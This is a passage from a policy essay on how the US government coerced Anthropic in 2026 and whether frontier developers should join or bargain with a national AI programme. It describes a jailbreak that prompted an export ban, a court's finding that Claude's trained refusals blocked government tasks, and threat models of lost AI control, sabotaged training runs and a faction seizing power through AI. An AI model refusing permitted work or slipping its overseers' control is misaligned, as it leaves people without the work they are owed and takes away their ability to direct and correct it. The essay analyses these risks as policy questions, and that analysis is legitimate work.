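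The government's main justification, a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated 2 March, three days after the posts. Hegseth signed formal determinations on 3 March under both supply-chain statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice on 4 March and the determination on 19 March. On the morning the notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memorandum.

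The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Amodei said it covered Claude only where customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. But Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look elsewhere, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet for a week, more than a million members of the public signed up for Claude each day.

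The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Judge Lin's account of the dispute, which runs to August, mentions the act only as something Hegseth proposed, and no order under it has become public since. Officials may have thought it safer to exclude Anthropic. A compulsory order would have tested an unsettled reading of the act, whereas the supply-chain statutes let the department exclude a company based on its own written findings.

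### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models into classified military systems hours after Trump's ban. OpenAI said the contract allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, and cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as the limits. After criticism, the company amended the agreement to say the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Altman conceded he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

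OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the same two uses, but Anthropic wanted the contract itself to forbid them, while OpenAI first accepted a contract that forbade whatever the law forbade. That would not have answered Amodei's complaint that the law on surveillance was out of date, though the later amendment came closer to doing so. In a leaked note to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". In March he apologised for the note.

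Shortly before the February meeting, Elon Musk's xAI signed a contract to bring its model, Grok, into classified settings. Less is known about its terms, but Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every AI contract, so xAI presumably accepted "any lawful use". Axios reported that Google, which was also in talks, would have to accept this too. These alternatives weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, although officials doubted that any of them could replace Claude immediately.

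### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A challenge under § 4713 has to start in the Washington appeals court, known as the D.C. Circuit, so the company could bring only the rest of its case before a trial judge in San Francisco.

On 26 March the trial judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay of her ruling. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, the war with Iran that had begun just after Trump's ban. From April, Anthropic could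 sell to civilian agencies again but remained shut out of Pentagon systems.

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of the evidence came from Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with it.

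On the § 3252 designation itself, Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" likely to sabotage military systems. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. She doubted that officials had ever believed their own claim. A few days before the designation, they had proposed treating Anthropic as essential. Afterwards they pursued a contract with it, and by April they were working with it on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos.

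Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, thought she had still gone too far, objecting in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

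On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the Maduro raid had then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

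The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Katsas wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department couldn't be expected to use old versions forever. The majority also held that officials could make a clean break without examining every possible use of Claude, and that notice afterwards was enough because they had needed to move quickly. It rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over the company's views on regulation.

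Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in § 4713 alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word means deliberate, deceptive subversion. Openly enforcing a restriction in a contract is neither deceptive nor subversive. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

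The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower § 3252. The courts disagree about motive, but they were also judging different acts. A dispute over a contract term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it less easily explains why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor should have to drop it from civilian work. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those wider measures.

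For other developers, the appeals ruling matters more because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against any developer that won't accept its terms.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who filed in support. The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation stands until the court agrees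 to rehear the case.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards and went to a limited group. A few days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern.

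Anthropic could comply with the directive only by turning the models off for everybody, though the directive didn't order a general shutdown. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality at the moment of use. Even a passport check at login would have left gaps, because many businesses had built the models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the restriction could reach any system that passed a foreign worker's request to the models. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

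The two sides agreed that the order concerned a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safeguards, but disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and called the order a misunderstanding. It added that applying a similar standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

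The government's version came mainly from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. He claimed that the White House had asked Amodei earlier that week to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the treasury secretary because Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. Separately, a team at Britain's AI Security Institute said it had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request.

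Officials therefore had some reason for concern, and there is no direct evidence that they were continuing the Pentagon's quarrel. But a ban on foreigners is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. Officials most likely chose the power they could use fastest and accepted that it didn't fit the problem well.

Allied governments were alarmed. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and French politicians urged Europeans to buy from Mistral instead. Anthropic, which had just filed for a stock market listing, complied but objected in public and negotiated. It doesn't appear to have gone to court.

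In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small number of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the controls on Fable 5 were gone, and said his officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve" it. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. By then it had added new filters that blocked the reported technique in the vast majority of cases. It also published four commitments to the government:

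- to give officials more access to test models and safeguards before release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff
- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to supply staff and computing power for government-led research on AI security
- to help develop common security standards for the industry

Neither side has publicly called these commitments conditions, though the timing suggests that they helped. The first commitment, to more government review before release, went furthest. Trump's executive order of 2 June had made such review voluntary. Within a month, after another order had taken its best models off the market, Anthropic was promising more of it.

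### Warning, cost and the speed of the courts

Anthropic had months of warning in the Pentagon dispute, but only three days between the ultimatum and the deadline. It knew what the department wanted and had already decided what it would refuse. In June the formal notice left no time to respond. If Sacks is right, the company had at most a few days' informal warning and may not have known what form the order would take. A developer can prepare for a contract dispute by deciding on its terms. To prepare for an order like the one in June, it would also need technical measures that take longer than an evening to build, such as a way to restrict a model to verified users.

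The harm from the February and March measures is hard to compare with the harm from the June order. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions in revenue if all the earlier measures stayed in force, but Judge Lin's injunction stopped most of them within a month. The government told her that the company's valuation had risen in the meantime. The June order lasted only 18 days, but it took the models away from every customer, and foreign customers learned that Washington could do so without notice.

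The Pentagon first demanded Claude without the two restrictions and didn't get it. Anthropic kept the restrictions but lost its place in military systems. The Pentagon got other suppliers on its own terms, and an appeals ruling that strengthens its bargaining position with all of them. The government got results faster in June, when it secured a fix and closer access to future models in under three weeks, and Anthropic got its products back.

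Courts made a difference only to part of the first episode. Judge Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, soon enough to protect its civilian business. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse a stay and more than six months to decide the case. If Anthropic had challenged the June order on the day it arrived, and a judge had moved as fast as Lin, a ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the government gave way. That timeline is optimistic, because Congress allows little judicial review of export-control decisions.

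### What the episodes show about a national programme

The Pentagon dispute shows that officials will threaten to compel a developer, and that they may punish it before they have written down their reasons. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they needed the developer's cooperation. The government punished Anthropic by excluding it, but a national programme would need developers to take part. Anthropic could refuse and stay in business partly because the government was willing to let it leave. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were ready to step in. If one company were far ahead of the rest, the government would lose more by excluding it and would be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act.

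The government came closest to forcing Anthropic to work for it during the phase-out. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. But Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so the episode doesn't show whether officials could have made an unwilling company do the work.

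The June order shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours, and that a developer may obey at once even if it thinks the order is mistaken. The order also cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from a model some of them had helped to build, and officials running a secret national project would probably exclude foreign researchers too. Eighteen days was too short to learn whether those staff would have stayed. The order did not require Anthropic to create or hand over anything, so it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a demand for its weights.

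Both episodes involved the same company and administration, which had come to distrust each other. A developer on better terms with the White House might get a private phone call instead of the public ultimatum Anthropic received. It would then have more time to negotiate, but less public attention and perhaps no formal order to challenge in court.

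## The case for taking part, and whether a national programme would be safer

Some people think a frontier developer should prepare to join a national programme willingly, even if nobody forces it to. The best-known case is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He forecasts, rather than recommends, a government project to build AGI. He thinks the project is inevitable, and that the open questions are when it will start and whether it will be competent. He doesn't advise companies, but his forecast gives them a reason to prepare, since a developer that had done so could help make the project competent and might avoid having to merge with its rivals in the middle of a crisis.

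### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Very capable AI is near. Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, to begin automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by 2030.
2. Superintelligence will decide military power. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the entire US arsenal would probably be obsolete.
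3. Companies can't keep it from foreign spies. If stealing the weights became the top priority of China's intelligence services, a developer would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for its data centres. Some of this only a government can provide.
4. No private person should command it. Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to one holding the nuclear button. He also thinks that commercial rivals would race past safety problems, and that regulators would be too slow to stop them.

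He concludes that the state must and will take charge. He expects officials to ignore the problem for too long and then act abruptly, as they did in March 2020, when Congress approved pandemic spending worth more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb project began in a similar way. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

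Aschenbrenner expects the AI project to be under way by 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. This could happen without outright nationalisation if developers worked for the Defense Department, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agreed to merge. If the government would punish a company for staying out, the merger would be coerced, even if the contract called it voluntary.

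*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes in more detail what a company might be joining. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists for the report. They favour a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. Officials would therefore oversee security, the control of the AI and the chain of command, and leave most of the research to the companies.

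The brothers also expect private investors to keep paying for much of the work. The largest cloud companies planned to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, so Congress would struggle to fund a project alone. Investors would receive profits from any model the project judged safe to sell. A developer's board would accept this much more readily than a seizure.

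### How near, and how decisive

The forecast about capabilities has held up well. Models now beat people with doctorates at many kinds of problem. In early 2025 insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was writing as much as half of their companies' code, and it now writes most of the code at the leading developers. US officials have moved more slowly. Situational Awareness predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a model showed that it could hack critical systems by itself. Officials did become alarmed about Anthropic's models in June 2026, but they responded with an export order that lasted 18 days.

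Progress could still stall. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that automated research might bring diminishing returns or need more chips than the United States has. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction, so they would rather governments slowed AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, similarly proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

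In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger it and nobody has a reliable way to check that a rival has stopped. A developer can plan without settling this dispute, because officials will act on their own beliefs about how near superintelligence is.

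The claim about military power is harder to test. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. An AI-designed cyberweapon might let one country subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A monopoly on power would require something more, such as a way to find every hidden submarine or shoot down every missile. Barnett and Scher warn that a national project might not achieve this, because even a superintelligence might be unable to stop an enemy from firing back.

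Aschenbrenner would reply that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a few years, so today's limits are a poor guide. That might be true, but no one can test it in advance. If Beijing believed it, it would react before the weapon existed.

### Spies, secrecy and outside checks

The best evidence for a national programme concerns security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model weights. He said security staff and managers knew about the flaws and did nothing for months. Former special forces operators who toured a data centre thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months.

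The brothers conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check how strong it is. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reached a compatible view from published work. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers. Stopping a determined state requires the fifth, but in 2024 no company met even the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

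The government could address weak security at companies without combining them into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group on the long-term effects of AI, argues that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Forethought couldn't tell which effect would be larger.

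The history of the Manhattan Project gives some support to this doubt. Officials kept the project's purpose from the vice president and most of Congress, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos still passed details of the bomb to Moscow. A national programme would also share the companies' security weaknesses, since it would hire many of the same people and buy many of the same Chinese-made electrical parts. Government help would probably make the weights harder to steal, but merging the companies would add less protection than Aschenbrenner suggests.

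Secrecy would also weaken outside checks. Rival developers now have the skill to spot dangerous behaviour in each other's models and a commercial reason to report it. Forethought fears that a single project could more easily hide a model trained to serve one person or faction, because fewer independent experts could examine it.

Harris and Harris reply that companies are secretive too, and that some use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. They want overseers to speak directly to researchers, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Officials would then learn more than they do now, but the public and independent scientists would learn less. Aschenbrenner accepts part of the worry and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

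### Racing at home and abroad

A single programme would end most commercial racing inside the United States, though teams within it might still compete. Forethought thinks the gain may be small. Regulation could also restrain several separate companies, and competition sometimes helps safety, because developers publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the United States' lead and give it time to slow down later. But China could pool its own developers' chips too, and might do it faster. A big US project would bring bureaucracy that could slow it down, and China might also try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Forethought's best guess is that a national project would make the race with China worse.

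Harris and Harris answer that China is already racing. Days after OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre venture, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI. This suggests Beijing responds to private projects too, although a plan of that size must have taken much longer than a few days to prepare.

Barnett and Scher rated four possible courses by how much of each danger they carry. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

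| Course | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Slow progress under threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project improves on the present course only by reducing misuse. Barnett and Scher mean misuse by terrorists who get hold of a model. Belfield ranks a national project as more prone to misuse than a private one, but he is thinking of a government that turns a model on its own citizens, so both papers could be right.

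Belfield prefers a partnership between companies and several allied governments. He ranks it above private and purely national projects for safety, legitimacy and peace, but below both for feasibility. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) discusses the broader idea of collaboration between governments. In a related note, Forethought tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable.

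### Deterrence by sabotage

China might sabotage an American bid for superintelligence before it could succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a bid would threaten China whether it succeeded or failed, because China would face either American domination or an AI that nobody controlled. They expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

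A hostile state would start by spying on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training, so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. The United States could build the data centre underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

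The Gladstone report concedes that the government couldn't hide a project that used so much electricity, but argues that China would also sabotage a private company that came close to superintelligence. That seems right, so a developer should plan for sabotage whether it is privately or state owned. Still, an official programme would remove any doubt about the purpose of the work and put the targets in one place.

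One weakness of the theory, as Barnett and Scher note, is that the standoff is stable only if each side can see the other's project and attack it. Security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting in Chinese intelligence. A national programme would aim to keep out both, so improving its security would give China more reason to strike early.

### Whether one programme would be easier to stop

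The government could close a single project with one decision, but it would need a law or an agreement among rivals to stop several companies. Barnett and Scher count this among the few advantages of a national project, and suggest that the project could turn into an effort to build the technology for enforcing a worldwide halt. Having fewer developers also reduces the chance that one of them builds a dangerous system by mistake.

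Officials would have started the programme to beat China, and Forethought expects this to make a pause politically harder when it mattered most. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in a race would accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

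The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, but the work continued after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wasn't close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost no one else did.

Harris and Harris want the ability to halt the project built in from the start. It would stop after a serious security breach, if its AI looked too hard to control, or if oversight was failing. Such rules would help most if somebody who didn't answer to the project's director could invoke them. Without that, the leaders of a single programme could easily stop it but would have strong reasons not to.

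### Who should be in command

Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence because its courts, elections and military traditions have lasted for centuries. He writes that companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and his return within days.

Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Competing companies have to sell their best models, which spreads the benefits, whereas a monopoly could keep its best models to itself. A programme could promise to share access and accept limits, but its leaders could break those promises more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. In the extreme case, a small group might use the AI to seize power.

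Probably the strongest objection to a single programme is that a few people could use it to seize power. Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons. That doesn't answer the objection, because a general who ordered a coup would need thousands of soldiers to obey. The Gladstone report itself warns that once AI does the research, a few people, or even one, could end up controlling a project's most advanced work.

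In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to government control of any kind. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that if the government part-owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation. Aschenbrenner agrees with most of this for ordinary technology but makes an exception for superintelligence because he regards it as a weapon. Thierer's case is therefore most persuasive if AI remains mainly a commercial product.

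There are also reasons to doubt that a national project is inevitable. Forethought points out that a government can become deeply involved through contracts and partnerships without merging companies. Belfield, like Wong and Shroff, thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, partly because confiscation would meet fierce opposition. Aschenbrenner's own definition of a national project is loose enough to include a relationship like Boeing's with the Pentagon. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that the government will become more involved, but much less confident that developers will have to merge with their rivals.

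### The separate case for public ownership

Some advocates of public ownership don't accept Aschenbrenner's premises. In August 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called the pursuit of AGI fanciful in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic might never make lasting profits, because models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. Schneier and Sanders said that if investors abandoned the companies, the government should take them over and preserve what is useful to the public.

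One proposal would split each company's research from its computing. Congress would oversee the research as it oversees the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computing like a water or electricity supply. The public would get open models trained on properly licensed data, and the country would waste less on rival training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

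In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take the companies without paying for them and without waiting for them to fail. He sees a contest over sovereignty between the public and a few very rich men who control a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks the state could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies, but he is probably wrong about the law, since the act no longer allows requisition and the Constitution requires compensation.

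A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use the companies for authoritarian control rather than the public good. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent this, so weak oversight would undermine their proposal. They would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. If much of a developer's value lies in what its staff know, and many of them leave, the public could end up owning little more than the buildings and an ageing model.

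Developers should still take the argument seriously. A demand for public ownership could follow a market crash rather than a military scare, and could come from politicians who want no involvement with the Pentagon.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements turn on facts that somebody could at least partly check.

| Question | Evidence for one programme | Evidence against it |
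|---|---|---|
| Can the government secure several companies at once? | Official test attackers still get in after companies adopt the required measures | The measures keep the attackers out at several companies |
| Would China speed up? | Chinese spending and chip use stay on trend after an American announcement | Beijing merges its developers or moves their chips to one project |
| Does competition erode safety? | Companies shorten their tests when a rival is about to release a model | Companies keep to their tests and report each other's flaws |
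| Would a national project stop when it should? | Leaders halt valuable work after a warning in an unannounced drill | Leaders explain the warning away |

The government could start on the security question immediately by having the same team try to break into each developer's systems. Evidence of China's reaction would come too late, because Washington would see it only after announcing a programme. Intelligence on how Beijing responded to smaller steps, such as Stargate or the 2024 commission's proposal, would partly substitute for it.

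No amount of evidence would settle some other disagreements. Forethought asks, for example, whether people should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and two boards could answer differently even if they agreed on every probability.

### What a company would prepare

A company that accepted the case for joining would begin with security clearances, because they take longest. Anthropic's took 18 months. The company could first put forward a small group from security, computing and safety, and tell other researchers honestly what joining would involve. Aschenbrenner mentions working in a SCIF, a sealed room for handling secrets, and having less freedom to leave. Harris and Harris want private firms to do faster background checks, which officials would then certify, but the president would probably have to authorise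 this by executive order.

Secure sites are a bigger problem. The Gladstone report recommends building new data centres far from cities, and says that teams studying existing ones had provisionally decided they couldn't be made secure enough. Few companies would build a remote data centre for a programme that might never exist. A company could start more cheaply by hiring people with experience of attacking such facilities to review the design of its next data centre, and by testing the strictest measures on a cluster of eight chips before paying for them at full scale.

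The company should also learn to run its best model on an isolated network, using its own machines. Preparing to join can make a company easier to coerce. For example, installing the weights on government computers would weaken its legal argument against an order to hand them over.

Safety work could easily get lost in a merger. Barnett and Scher recommend improving safety teams, model tests and commitments to stop if specified danger signs appear now, so that a national project inherits better versions of them. They also suggest planning well-defined safety research in advance for AI researchers to carry out. The company could add a record of known failures and choose one person to brief the project's director. Harris and Harris would make a full-time official responsible for AI control, with direct access to the project's leadership and a protected budget for talent and computing. Whether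 a developer should refuse to join without such conditions is a matter for bargaining.

Companies need a separate plan for foreign employees. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad. The brothers propose expanding Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that lets some non-citizens work with classified material, but many people would still fail the vetting or wait months for an answer. A company could keep unclassified projects ready for them and promise to pay them in the meantime. This matters most for staff on H-1B work visas, who usually have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. The company's lawyers should also stop managers from sorting staff by ancestry, because US law forbids discrimination by national origin and allows discrimination by citizenship only in limited cases, such as when a government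 contract requires it.

Civilian customers would want to know what they could still buy. Aschenbrenner expects commercial uses to follow once the danger has passed, much as Boeing built bombers before the 707 airliner. Customers can't wait that long, so a developer would want to keep selling an older model that the programme didn't need. Forethought suggests a longer-term arrangement in which a central project trains and tests models, then lets competing companies adapt them and sell access.

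The company would also need contracts that let it withdraw a model at short notice. If it joined without a government order, it probably couldn't rely on the Defense Production Act's protection against customers' claims.

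## The case for bargaining over terms

One view is that a developer should trade its cooperation for conditions, because the state gains more from a willing developer than from a coerced one. Joining a national programme unconditionally would leave the developer little say over how officials run it, and refusing outright might leave it none, because officials can turn to a rival. On this view, the developer should negotiate before a demand arrives if possible, and otherwise during the demand.

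DuPont won terms for its plutonium work, but the government could meet them by paying the company and letting it leave. An AI developer would also want a say in how the state trains and uses its models, and it would find promises about that much harder to enforce.

### Where a developer's leverage comes from

Most of the leverage comes from the staff. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there can leave for a rival. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, adds that a surprising share of the most important researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Higher pay may not keep them in a job they have come to dislike.

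These people are also hard to replace because so much of what they know is unwritten. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still hadn't caught up with the leading developers. jhallard thinks a successful team depends on a particular combination of people, so a government that tried to assemble one would probably have the same trouble.

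Rapid AI progress also gives the developer bargaining power, because officials need a steady supply of new models. jhallard estimates that a model obtained by force would fall behind the best within three months, and that within a year skilled hobbyists might be running something better at home. jhallard also imagines a company that retrains its model under orders but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month, and the research leaders spend their time reorganising teams. Both the estimate and the scenario are informed guesswork, since no government has yet forced a frontier developer to work against its will.

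Developers have less leverage if a rival is willing to sign, or if AI automates their research. jhallard contrasts a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee research done mostly by AI. Governments have long experience of handling executives, whom they can replace or threaten with personal liability. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had become the main reason for faster progress. If he is right, developers' leverage is already shrinking, and they will get better terms now than later.

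### How much the state could concede

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's willing cooperation is worth 100 to the state, its forced cooperation 60, and a deal with the best rival 70. If talks fail, officials will choose the rival. They could therefore accept conditions that reduce the value of the developer's cooperation by less than 30 and still do better than they would with the rival.

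| Situation | Willing | Forced | Best rival | Most the state could concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| The rival improves | 100 | 60 | 95 | 5 |
| Every rival asks for the same terms | 100 | 60 | 70, less the same concessions | 40 |
| Automation makes staff less important | 100 | 85 | 70 | 15 |

When every rival asks for the same terms, officials who switch developers make the same concessions and get a weaker model. Their best alternative is then to force the developer, which is worth 60, so they could concede up to 40. A developer may therefore gain more if its rivals adopt similar conditions than if it improves its own model. But each company is tempted to sign while the others hold out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem with slowing down, which no company can risk doing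 alone. Companies could publish their conditions separately, but an agreement to insist on them together would raise competition law questions.

The last column is an upper limit on concessions, and officials will try to concede much less. Threats help them do so. A threatened supply-chain designation would leave the company worse off if talks failed, so it will settle for less, even though its cooperation is still just as valuable to the state.

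Officials also care about precedent. Hegseth wanted the same language in every AI contract, and an exception for Anthropic could have led other companies to ask for one. If officials valued avoiding that precedent at 10, the most they could concede at the starting point would fall from 30 to 20.

### Before a demand or during one

Before the government makes a demand, a company has no deadline and officials haven't publicly committed to winning. The company can also write its conditions into the contract it offers every customer, which would strengthen its legal grounds for refusing a priority order that omitted those conditions.

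The drawback of bargaining early is that officials who don't yet need anything from a company have little reason to promise it much, and they can reopen whatever they do promise. Anthropic had both its red lines in a signed agreement in July 2025, but by that autumn the Pentagon was asking it to drop them.

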